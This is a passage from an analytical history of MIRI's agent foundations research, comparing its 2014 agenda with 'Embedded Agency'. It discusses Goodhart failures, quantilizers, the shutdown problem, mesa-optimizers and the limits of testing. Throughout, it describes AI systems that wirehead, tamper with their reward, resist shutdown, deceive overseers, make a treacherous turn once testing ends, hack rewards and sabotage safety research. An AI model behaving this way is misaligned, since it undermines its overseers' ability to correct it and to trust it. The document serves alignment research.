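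In a simple example of the regressional kind, a plan's proxy score is its true value plus noise, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. A plan with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true value of only 2, because on average half of its score is noise. A higher score still predicts a higher true value. Manheim and Garrabrant regarded this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

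A Bayesian estimate can correct for the disappointment and sometimes improve the choice too. Demski and Garrabrant gave a case in which true values vary around zero by about 1, and each score adds noise of either +10 or −10 with equal probability. Suppose one plan scores 10.5 and another scores −8. Someone who trusts the scores picks the first plan, whose true value is almost certainly 0.5. A Bayesian works out that the second has a true value of 2 and picks that one. But this depends on a prior that describes the world well enough, which is the realizability assumption again.

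Extremal failures are harder to foresee because a weak optimiser may never reach the region where the proxy fails. Demski and Garrabrant suggested that as optimisation becomes stronger, the four kinds of failure appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A designer who has dealt with regressional failures may therefore still face the others.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation of a proxy stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They proved that which form occurs depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large gaps between proxy and goal are, with long tails favouring damage.

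*Embedded Agency* adds Goodhart's law to the list of problems, but the danger was already known. Soares and Fallenstein had described a system that cures cancer by kidnapping test subjects, and the smiling mechanical figures are an extremal Goodhart failure. Soares and Fallenstein treated such cases as reasons to specify values better and to ask the operators about gaps in the examples. Demski and Garrabrant studied the failure of proxies as a subject in itself and also considered limiting how hard an agent optimises.

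### Quantilizers

The best-developed way to limit optimisation is the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a distribution over actions that people trust, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It then ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one of those at random.

Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and on average the proxy overestimates a plan by at most *c* = 0.2 points. The total overestimate is then at most 200 points. In the worst case, all of it falls on the plans that the quantilizer keeps:

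| Rule | Plans kept | Largest expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Top 10% | 100 | 2 |
| Top 5% | 50 | 4 |
| Top 1% | 10 | 20 |
| Pick the best plan | 1 | 200 |

The bound is *c*/*f*, so someone who can accept an overestimate of 4 points would set *f* to 0.2/4, or 5%. This doesn't require knowing which plans the proxy overestimates. MIRI stated the result in terms of harm. The expected harm from choosing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution, and from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

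The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If an ordinary action has a small chance of disaster, choosing from the top 1% can make disaster 100 times as likely. The bound also weakens with repetition. Over ten choices from the top 10%, a particular series of actions can become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant added that a smaller *f* may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Their other objection, that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers too, is the one that defeated utility indifference.

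MIRI presented quantilizers in 2015 as an error-tolerant design that might avoid drastic strategies such as seizing resources. Quantilizers therefore continue part of the work on domesticity. But a quantilizer limits how unusual its actions are without limiting how much they change the world. If people often take actions with large effects, a quantilizer that imitates them will too.

### Pointers to value

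Demski and Garrabrant also asked whether a more capable agent could help its makers specify what they want. If AIXI's programmers pressed a reward button whenever they approved, AIXI could get the most reward by taking control of the button. This is called wireheading. If the button were inside the agent, in a box that works out what people would reward, the agent would still have an incentive to tamper with the box.

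In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a change that does remove it. Suppose an agent can make a sandwich, which the box would score at 10, or alter the box so that it always gives 1,000. An agent that tries to maximise the box's future output alters the box. Dewey's observation-utility agent instead predicts the result of each plan and scores that result with the box as it is now. The sandwich scores 10, while a world with an altered box and no sandwich scores 0, so the agent makes the sandwich.

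This works only if the box already measures the right thing. The agent can learn more about human values over time, but someone must first specify how it should learn. It needs a reliable way to identify humans, or it might satisfy something that only resembles one. Even if it finds the right people, it may try to make them easier to please. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", and gave the example of a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug.

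"Embedded Agency" asks for stable pointers to value, which direct an agent toward values it can't read directly without giving it a reason to tamper with their source. Changing where feedback comes from may be part of the answer. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a corrupted sensor can report a high reward even when the situation is bad. If some of the feedback comes from elsewhere, the agent can still learn that the situation is bad.

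This covers most of the 2014 problem of operator modelling. Both problems require an agent to find people inside its model of the world and work out what they want. Demski and Garrabrant also compared the task to helping a toddler, who may be too irrational to have consistent goals, may want things that make no sense in the helper's picture of the world, and may give almost any answer if the helper asks in the right way. "Embedded Agency" thus dropped the name "operator modelling" but kept the subject, and explained more clearly how the agent might manipulate the operator.

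### Where the six problems went

Stable pointers do not cover everything else under the old headings, and some of the missing problems had left the agent foundations list before 2018. The 2016 machine learning agenda shows which ones:

| 2014 problem | 2016 machine learning agenda | 2018 restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Part of averting instrumental incentives | Listed under robust delegation |
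| Utility indifference | Discussed under the same topic | No entry; closest to corrigibility |
| Domesticity | Impact measures; partly mild optimisation | No entry; quantilizers cover part of it |
| Ambiguity identification | A topic of its own | No entry; extremal Goodhart describes the danger |
| Operator modelling | No topic of its own; related work under human imitation | Value learning and stable pointers |
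| Normative uncertainty | Absent | No entry |

Taylor and colleagues extended these problems. They wanted a way to switch an agent's goal that gives the agent no reason to cause or prevent the switch, makes it preserve its ability to switch, and leaves it with reasonable beliefs about what causes a switch. The last two conditions address the failures that Soares and colleagues had found. Taylor and colleagues also hoped for a general method of removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources, where earlier work had dealt with one incentive at a time.

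MIRI dropped domesticity and ambiguity identification from its account of agent foundations because it had assigned them to another programme. By the time of the restatement that programme had largely stalled, but other researchers were working on similar problems. Taylor and colleagues noted that a 2016 survey by Dario Amodei and others, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", covered both side effects and systems that encounter situations unlike their training examples. They considered the technical challenge in the second case to be the same as in ambiguity identification.

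Normative uncertainty is the only one of the six problems that neither later text took up. Soares and Fallenstein thought most of the work on it was not yet ready for technical research, so a list of technical puzzles could omit it without implying that anyone had solved it or considered it unimportant. It was still clearly dropped rather than merged, because an agent could refer perfectly to its operators' values and still not know what to do where those values give no answer.

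### The shutdown problem in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers have also taken up the shutdown problem. Later theorems that build on those of Soares and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often give something up to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposed making shutdown the AI's goal. Such an AI has no reason to resist its programmers, but like the factory robot with a reward of 100, it might alarm people to make them press the button. Goldstein argued that the proposal can overcome this problem.

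A proposal from 2025 would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good day's work to a bad one of the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Together with some other conditions, these preferences provably make it maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The factory robot would therefore work normally, because distracting the programmers would lose it a point and it would ignore the greater chance of a long run. The proof applies to agents that already have these preferences, and developers would still have to train the preferences reliably into real systems. No proposal had become the accepted solution by 2026.

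## Conflict between an agent's parts: the problem that was added

Subsystem alignment, the last of the four subproblems in "Embedded Agency", concerns conflict inside a single agent, whereas the shutdown problem is a conflict between an agent and its makers. Nothing on the 2014 list is called subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant gave the example of an agent that is trying to save the world and needs money to do it. If it creates a subagent whose only goal is to make money, the two agents have different goals, and the subagent might suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world to earn a little more.

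### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant gave three reasons why an agent might come to contain parts with other aims:

- **Subgoals:** splitting a task up may be the only efficient way to do it. A system that builds houses might create a part that designs stairs. That part should care about stairs only as they fit into a house, but it can't be a second house-builder, or the system hasn't split the task at all.
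- **Pointers:** a part is too small to carry the whole system's goal, so it has to work from some indirect sign of success. The stair designer may then do better by convincing the rest of the system that its stairs are good than by designing good stairs. A successor might solve this by learning its maker's values, but a part has to stay smaller than the whole.
- **Search:** people often find a solution by looking through a large space of possibilities. Researchers train a translation program, for example, because that is easier than writing one. If the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the solution may itself be something that searches, with an objective nobody chose.

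Demski and Garrabrant thought the first two might not be very hard for parts that people or the agent design on purpose, because someone who knew how to delegate a goal safely could apply the same method to a subsystem. But a problem-solver eventually divides a problem as far as it knows how and must then search for a solution by trial and error. Most of what is distinctive about subsystem alignment therefore comes from this search. A reader called bfinn compared it to recruitment, in which shareholders looking for a manager to pursue their interests may appoint one with a different agenda.

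Other readers doubted that the parts would be dangerous. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that a subagent need not have long-term goals. When he writes a post, his only goal is to make it good, yet he doesn't recheck every word, perhaps because the goal has a time limit or because he considers only normal strategies. nostalgebraist, who builds machine learning models at work, pointed out that engineers already deal with parts whose measured objective differs from the real one. One of those models only chooses which items to show a user, and replacing it with a superhuman intelligence would do little harm if the output stayed the same.

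Both objections work for parts whose limits a designer can set. They are weaker for the parts that most need intelligence, such as those that plan or model the world, because the rest of the agent needs rich outputs from them. A designer also cannot set a time limit for a subagent without knowing that it exists.

### Robustness to scale

Demski and Garrabrant illustrated the danger with a deliberately crude agent made of two parts. One forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy. The other acts, and uses those beliefs to measure how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, the easiest way for it to measure well may be to fool the belief-forming part. Shah thought the main fault in this design was that the belief-forming part cannot see what the agent does. For example, if it could see the agent covering its own camera, it could discount what the camera shows.

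A reader asked how the belief-forming part could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that it might accept a small loss of accuracy to trick the other parts into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable, in the extreme by destroying anything surprising. He considered this fairly unrealistic, and expected a badly built system to go off in some random direction long before one of its parts pursued its intended goal so single-mindedly.

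The general lesson comes from a post of February 2018. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asked whether a design for a safe AI still works, or at least fails gracefully, when its capabilities change. He separated three kinds of change:

- **Scaling up:** the design should not depend on the system being too weak to find certain strategies. One that steers an AI by means of restrictions may fail once the AI is clever enough to get around them.
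- **Scaling down:** the design should not depend on the system being strong enough. A system might predict what people would approve of and act on the prediction. If its predictions are slightly wrong and it builds many of them on top of one another, the errors can multiply until it is optimising for something close to random.
- **Relative scale:** the design should not depend on the parts being about equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another looks for faults in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

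Suppose the checker wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A suggester that comes up with ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting one through. A suggester that goes through a million will find about a thousand that pass, even though the checker's error rate is the same.

The third kind matters most for subsystem alignment. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi questioned it, seeing no general reason to expect large differences in power between parts, especially if the same method trains both. But Demski and Garrabrant's example of a generative adversarial network counts against this. In such a network, one neural network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from real data. Training can fail if either gets too far ahead, because the other then has no useful signal to learn from. When search produces a new part by accident, there is even less reason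 to expect its power to match that of the other parts.

Garrabrant wrote the post to explain robustness to scale, not to argue that people should insist on it. He expected capabilities to grow quickly and was very worried by plans that lacked this robustness, but he accepted that people might have to depend on systems without it and avoid pushing them too far. Robustness to scaling down took longer to gain support. *Robustness to Scaling Down: More Important Than I Thought*, a 2022 post from the alignment company Conjecture, says its author had only recently come to see the value of this property.

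### Optimisers that nobody designed

Evolution is the standard example of a search process producing a searcher. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and it produced people, who plan and solve problems themselves. Their desires are correlated with reproduction, but they also want many other things, and some of them understand evolution well enough to manipulate it. Demski and Garrabrant's point was that an agent that wanted to maximise reproduction might use a process like evolution, and would then get creatures with their own aims, so the example doesn't require evolution itself to have a goal.

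*Embedded Agency* gives a general reason to expect a system found by search to aim at something other than the search's goal. Repeating the whole original search would be pointless, so the system has to aim at something easier that usually goes along with success. A search for a good pizza-maker might produce a system that aims at kneading dough and chopping ingredients. This is harmless while conditions resemble those in training, but in new conditions a capable system may find a way to get more kneading and chopping without making any pizza.

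The argument about search and the evolution example both date from the 2018 text, before "mesa-optimizers" replaced "optimization daemons". The newer term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, which first appeared on 5 June 2019 according to MIRI's *Revisions* page. In that paper, the original search is the base optimizer, and a solution that itself optimises is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix used as the opposite of "meta". The paper was already under way when the 2018 series came out. MIRI (2018) announced it as forthcoming in a November 2018 fundraising post, under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem".

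On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguished two problems. Outer alignment means matching the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to what people want. Inner alignment means matching the objective the trained model pursues to the loss function. The 2018 heading covers more than inner alignment because it also includes parts an agent creates on purpose.

Researchers disagreed about how likely accidental optimisers are. Taylor wrote two posts about daemons while she was at MIRI, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* entry. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* argues for the claim in its title. One commenter there doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, because low-level systems in the human brain, such as those for vision, never seem to try to take over.

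Demski later replied to such doubts in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He thought too many people were looking for flaws in the plausibility arguments of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, when he regarded those arguments as merely illustrative. He wanted a strong argument that the problem would not arise, because showing that an argument's assumptions fail in some case does not show that the case is safe. The disagreement is therefore partly about the burden of proof. The visual system is some evidence that powerful processing can exist without daemons, but it can't rule them out in a different kind of system.

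### What testing can't establish

A system produced by search might make a treacherous turn once testing ends. Demski considered one defence in his 2020 additions on this subject, which MIRI announced as a discussion of "predicting rare catastrophes". The defence is to simulate the end of training repeatedly during training, so that the system can't distinguish the simulations from the real end. Demski expected this to work poorly, because machine learning ordinarily aims at good average performance, whereas a treacherous turn is an error placed where it does the most damage. Trainers can't tell the system which moments matter most, because the defence depends on the system being unable to identify them.

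He then used a simplified problem to show how little testing can prove. A program whose code nobody can understand prints a series of ones and zeros. A 1 is acceptable, and a 0 is a catastrophe.

1. Take all the programs of length *L*. For each program *p*, let *W<sub>p</sub>* be the position of the first 0 that it prints. If *p* never prints a 0, it is trustworthy and *W<sub>p</sub>* is infinite.
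2. Let *BB*(*L*) be the largest finite value of *W<sub>p</sub>* among these programs:

$$BB(L) = \max\{\,W_p : p \text{ has length } L \text{ and } W_p < \infty\,\}$$

3. A program that has printed *BB*(*L*) ones is certainly trustworthy, since no program of its length prints its first 0 later than that. After fewer ones, a tester who knows only the program's length can't be certain.
4. *BB*(*L*) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. In the worst case, no computable amount of testing is enough.

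The fourth step follows from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it stops. Suppose a computable function *f* were always at least as large as *BB*. To find out whether some program stops, one could write a second program that prints a 1 for each step the first one runs and a 0 when it stops. If no 0 appeared within the first *f*(*L*) outputs, where *L* is the second program's length, the first program would never stop. This test would work for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so *f* can't exist.

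The function grows suddenly even for tiny machines. Its usual version gives the maximum number of steps a simple Turing machine can take before it stops, which is 6 for machines with two internal states, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five.

Averaging over programs doesn't help. There are about 2<sup>*L*</sup> programs of *L* bits. Even if all but one of them were easy cases, the average would be around *BB*(*L*)/2<sup>*L*</sup>, which still outgrows every computable function. Short programs deserve somewhat more trust because they have less room for a hidden exception, but this advantage disappears quickly as *L* increases. Limiting computing time doesn't solve the problem either, because a program can spread a long calculation over many outputs, printing a 1 after each small step.

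The argument is valid, but it depends on three strong assumptions:

- **The tester demands certainty.** Suppose there are a million programs of some length. Half are trustworthy, one prints its first 0 at *BB*(*L*), and the rest fail within 100 outputs. A tester picks one at random and sees 100 ones. The chance that it is the bad one is now about 1 in 500,000, although certainty is as far away as ever.
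- **The program has unlimited memory.** A real computer with *m* bits of memory and no input must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, and then it repeats itself. Testing could therefore settle the matter in principle, but with only 300 bits this might take more than 10<sup>90</sup> steps.
- **Nobody can read the code.** Demski wrote that the problem would be easy if people could. "Transparency" is one of the topics that he and Garrabrant listed under subsystem alignment.

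Accepting less than certainty helps only if the program is chosen at random. Training selects programs because they perform well in tests, so it could favour one that behaves well only in tests. Such a program needs only some way to recognise that testing has ended, so it needn't be a Busy Beaver. The calculation refutes the idea that enough good behaviour proves a program safe, but it doesn't show how likely a trained system is to be deceptive.

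Soares and Fallenstein argued against relying on tests because tests may leave out some feature of the real world, and gave Bird and Layzell's oscillator as an example. Demski's argument applies even if the tests are perfectly realistic.

### Forerunners

The writing of 2014 and 2015 comes close to subsystem alignment in several places, including the oscillator example, but none of them discusses how to search without creating an adversary. The search that produced the oscillator found something its makers had not intended or foreseen, but the circuit was not itself searching for anything. Soares and Fallenstein's example of contraceptives was about people ignoring what natural selection "intended", whereas Demski and Garrabrant's lesson from evolution was that a search can produce an optimiser by accident. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to build only corrigible subagents,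 but they were considering subagents that it builds deliberately.

Yudkowsky stated that problem soon afterwards in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*. He wrote that the appearance of humans was wonderful from a human point of view, but not from the standpoint of genetic fitness or of stable, well-understood optimisation. He argued that a powerful AI should not let its own optimisation produce new optimisers in the same way, whether deliberately or by accident. The LessWrong Wiki dates the page to "probably" 2016, while Demski and Garrabrant's bibliography gives 2015. The wiki also traces a similar idea to Wei Dai, in a thread on the SL4 mailing list.

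A second line of work began from Solomonoff induction. In its March 2018 plan, MIRI gave "benign induction" as the central example of a subsystem alignment problem and suggested Paul Christiano's essay "What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?" as an introduction. Christiano had argued in 2016 that some short programs in Solomonoff's prior simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe output correct predictions until an important one came up, and output a false prediction at that point.

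Bayes' law can't separate such a program from an honest one beforehand, because both fit all the evidence so far. The shorter one gets more weight, as with the two programs in Bensinger's anvil example. The adversary was among the hypotheses from the beginning because the prior includes every program, so nobody had to design or train it.

### How new the problem was

The problem's forerunners suggest that it was always implicit in reasoning about embedded agents. An embedded agent is made of parts, and if it learns by considering a rich set of hypotheses, some of those hypotheses may contain agents. The problem appears even in an idealised predictor that involves no neural networks.

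The main alternative explanation is machine learning. Demski and Garrabrant introduced search with the example of machine translation, and complained that the only known way to optimise is to look through many things one doesn't understand and see which work. That fairly describes training a neural network, which was the dominant way to build AI by 2018, whereas the 2014 agenda was neutral about methods. But machine learning explains the problem's growing prominence better than its origin, since Yudkowsky's example was natural selection and Christiano's was the universal prior.

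The 2014 agenda might have included this problem implicitly, if solving any of its fifteen problems would have required solving this one too. Naturalized induction is the most likely candidate, because malign hypotheses are a problem for predictors. But Soares proposed to judge a predictor by a score that adds up its errors. Suppose a predictor's total loss is never more than 100 bits worse than that of the best hypothesis. It could still give the wrong answer 99.9% confidence ten times, since each such mistake adds about 10 bits to the loss. If those ten predictions decided whether a dangerous machine was switched on, relying on the predictor would be disastrous even though it was close to ideal by Soares's standard.

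Vingean reflection and corrigibility don't cover the problem either, because they concern successors and subagents that an agent knows it is creating. The list therefore gained one problem, which researchers had recognised between the two texts. This is a smaller addition than the new heading suggests, because a solution to robust delegation would also solve much of the problem in cases where an agent deliberately designs its parts.

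Experiments on language models have since given the addition some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, which no part of the training had rewarded. Further training made it behave well in ordinary conversation but not in tasks where it acted on its own, so tests that resembled conversation would have missed the problem. These results show that training can produce aims nobody intended, but not that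 the models contain a separate optimiser with a stable objective of its own, the more specific possibility that Demski and Garrabrant described.

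## Whether the purpose of the research changed

The purpose of the research is the reason for working on the problems, and it could have changed even if the list of problems had stayed the same. Soares and Fallenstein called their agenda a "call to arms", while Demski and Garrabrant called their subject a puzzle, but that may only be a difference in tone. A change of purpose should also show in what people expected the research to achieve and in what they chose to work on.

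### From safety engineering to confused concepts

Soares and Fallenstein argued from the standards of safety-critical engineering:

1. People might build a smarter-than-human system out of heuristics that work for reasons nobody quite understands.
2. Ordinary AI research might not supply the missing theory in time, because people have often applied a technology before they had a theory of it.
3. Where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights have to come first.

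On its website, MIRI similarly introduced Soares and Fallenstein's agenda as work on the tools and theory most likely to help with "engineering robustly beneficial systems".

Demski and Garrabrant kept the first two steps. They observed that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without understanding any of these problems, and they thought researchers were unlikely to resolve the difficulties just by trying to build more capable systems. But they replaced the third step. They argued that current concepts of agency are probably the wrong basic ones, because they don't transfer well to an agent inside its world. Developers who still relied on them while building powerful systems would be in "a bad position". Soares and Fallenstein had called it "crucial" for the theory to come first.

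The new claim is weaker, and Demski and Garrabrant defended it less fully. Concepts that fail in principle can still be good enough for engineers, who build bridges using Newtonian mechanics although it is wrong for very fast objects. Demski and Garrabrant said that treating an agent as separate from its world is an approximation that gets worse as AI systems become smarter. If so, the confusion would matter most for the most dangerous systems. But they left out the arguments over whether AI needs particular conceptual insights, which they said were long. "Embedded Agency" gives readers who doubted Soares and Fallenstein's third step little new reason to accept it.

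### Whether each problem stood for a failure

Demski and Garrabrant denied that they were, in most cases, connecting a research problem directly to a way for AI to fail. Soares and Fallenstein had made such connections for most of their topics:

| 2014 topic | Failure they connected with it |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | An agent takes control of its own observations instead of achieving the intended goal |
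| Decision theory | A system with the right goals still acts in undesirable ways because it reasons badly about counterfactuals |
| Logical uncertainty | None in particular, only unreliable reasoning |
| Vingean reflection | A system misjudges a change to itself, and its more intelligent successor inherits the mistake |
| Error tolerance | An agent deceives its programmers or resists correction |
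| Value specification | An agent achieves its stated goal by harmful means |

The 2014 agenda and MIRI's later explanations conflict most clearly on decision theory. In the November 2018 afterword, MIRI gave systems being "too Bayesian" as an example of what it was not predicting. In the 2019 article, Demski and Garrabrant changed the example to systems being "bad at counterfactuals" or "bad at world-modeling". Soares and Fallenstein had warned of almost exactly the first of these in the 2014 agenda, so readers who expected solving each problem to prevent a particular failure were not simply misreading it.

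The agenda's general argument, however, was less direct. It said that an ideal theory would give designers something to check practical heuristics against, which Demski and Garrabrant could have accepted. They also connected some problems directly to failures, including wireheading and the treacherous turn. Their denial fits decision theory and world-models better than it fits robust delegation or subsystem alignment.

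Soares (2017) used both kinds of argument in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, comparing alignment with building rockets, space probes and secure software. Rockets explode more often than aeroplanes crash, because they are under greater stress and small faults do more damage. Engineers can correct a space probe's software after launch only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that applies corrections all work. Secure software has to withstand an attacker who may combine a dozen individually harmless flaws into a harmful one.

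These comparisons are arguments for care, but Soares wrote in a footnote that MIRI's aim was to become "fundamentally less confused". He said that even with an arbitrarily large computer, people could not write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

Yudkowsky's essay "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (October 2018), which Demski and Garrabrant cited, uses rockets to make a different point. It imagines people trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. They lack the physics, unlike Soares's rocket engineers, who know it and have to be careful. The language of confusion had already appeared in a footnote in 2017, before the restatement, and by 2018 it was central to the argument.

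### Dewey's criticism and MIRI's reply

In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI a grant but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He assessed only the research under the first heading of the 2014 agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD). He took its aim to be a complete and principled description of the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making.

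Dewey agreed that existing descriptions were incomplete or unsatisfying, and that mistakes in the design of a powerful AI system could do serious harm. But he doubted that anyone could use the results. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to HRAD work but did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also found it plausible that the descriptions MIRI wanted would be too demanding for any practical system. Rice and Manheim thought this implied that the research would be irrelevant if people built advanced AI before it succeeded.

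Replying in the comments, Soares accepted, with a change of wording, a summary of MIRI's reasoning which said that designers without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and that even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. This explains why ignorance would be dangerous, but not why MIRI's research would remove it in time. His argument that the research would help "in a gestalt way" answers Dewey better, because it means engineers can use a theory to improve how they think, even if no machine runs it.

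By that standard, AIXI would be a less convincing example to Dewey. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that AIXI made them feel they really understood agents like Alexei, the video-game player. Dewey could still answer that nobody had used that understanding to make a real system safer. Shannon's ideal chess player led to programs that approximated it, but MIRI had no comparable success to point to.

Another critic, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the 2014 agenda, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The critic thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. This objection applies equally to the 2014 agenda and *Embedded Agency*, since neither proposed building prototypes.

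### Which case each text makes

Rice and Manheim's four justifications for HRAD research differ in what the research has to produce, and they attract different objections:

| Justification | What the research has to produce | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding relevant to safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Less confusion, with or without an exact theory | A rough theory is too far removed from real systems; other research also reduces confusion |
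| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent | No such theory exists, or nobody could apply it |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict any agent | The same as for precise specification |

Only incidental utility makes no claim about priority. Each of the other three implies that HRAD research is the most important kind of AI safety research and that alignment is impossible without it. Rice and Manheim combined the conditions for this stronger claim in a formula:

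$$M \wedge \neg L \wedge \big(D \vee (E \wedge H) \vee R\big)$$

- *M*: AI safety matters.
- *L*: research on the safety of machine learning systems is promising.
- *D*: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align advanced AI.
- *E*: people can find a precise theory.
- *H*: a precise theory would help.
- *R*: people can find a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

Dewey's criticism is mainly about *H*. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah denied *E* because he expected MIRI's theories would always be relatively imprecise. Paul Christiano seems to have denied it too, since he thought the details of good reasoning might be messy. Someone who accepts *D* can concede all of this and still defend the research.

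But *D* also has a problem. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of abstraction, and imprecise otherwise. For example, a precise theory of economics would explain markets in terms of individual preferences, and then inflation in terms of markets. Shah objected that an imprecise theory of agency wouldn't help, because there are too many levels between it and a real AI system.

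Soares and Fallenstein relied mostly on *E* and *H*. They wanted an exact description of the problem an agent faces, which practical heuristics could then approximate. This goal isn't quite precise specification, since they didn't expect anyone to build an agent directly from the theory. Demski and Garrabrant relied on *D*. They hoped better understanding would help future developers analyse their systems and be confident about how those systems would behave, but they didn't promise a theory that could predict every agent. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for prediction, although critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI. John Wentworth did hold it, and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing to the underlying physics in principle but makes many predictions possible in practice.

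"Embedded Agency" therefore requires less of the theory than the 2014 agenda does. The formula calls for an argument that research on machine learning safety is unpromising, and "Embedded Agency" also makes no such argument. Demski and Garrabrant even described much of the more directly applied alignment research as excellent.

But people at MIRI had argued for deconfusion before the restatement. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that any technique usable in a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open.

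Some evidence suggests that MIRI wanted the new framing to correct misunderstandings. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in the afterword that discussing the problems as a practical strategy had caused some. In its November 2018 update, MIRI reported that Soares repeatedly met people who had read its papers and deeply misunderstood why it did the research. But Demski and Garrabrant didn't mention Dewey in their closing argument, and Soares had already given the main answer in 2017. Although the framing gives less weight to the conditions that Dewey doubted, nothing shows that his criticism caused it.

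### Deconfusion and undisclosed research

In the same update, Soares extended the idea of deconfusion to everything MIRI was doing. One of his examples was the phrase "reasoning about the real world". Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, so nobody worries that they will take over the world, however much computing power they have. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the world, but Soares could not explain what reasoning about the world means. Ancient people who thought that spirits filled the forest were doing it, even though their model was badly wrong, while a program with a perfect model of a chessboard is not.

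Soares judged results by how much confusion they removed. He valued logical induction less for any particular theorem than for giving a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. This standard makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. Soares acknowledged that the evidence consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

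The update also described new research that was not on the 2014 or 2018 lists. It grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted a new basis for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and built software to test their intuitions. Soares described this as a new approach to the same sort of problem, and said that people unmoved by logical inductors would probably dislike it too.

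MIRI decided not to publish most of its results, old or new, unless it had a specific reason to. It gave several reasons:

- Half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, and explaining them takes time.
- Researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of every idea in advance.
- A theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI.

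Soares used two comparisons to explain the last reason. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for the result of each calculation. It makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to share. Probability theory by itself can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the development of machine learning. He didn't know which one a theory of alignment would resemble.

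This departs further from the 2014 agenda than the language of curiosity does. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their theory might help AI in general, but they expected it to help alignment in particular and published it. By 2018 MIRI considered the risk of advancing AI in general serious enough to justify secrecy. Others had worried about this earlier, including Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory and gave the risk as a reason for stopping his own research on decision theory.

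Readers discussed the policy under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), a post linking to the update. Ben Pace thought it bad for building the field but sensible for an organisation that wanted only research progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits learn from published work. TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on low impact, mild optimisation and corrigibility, worried about duplicating results MIRI already had. Another reader suggested that MIRI had created some of its own confusion by using "optimization" both for finding the maximum of a function and for an agent's efforts to change its surroundings.

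### What researchers worked on

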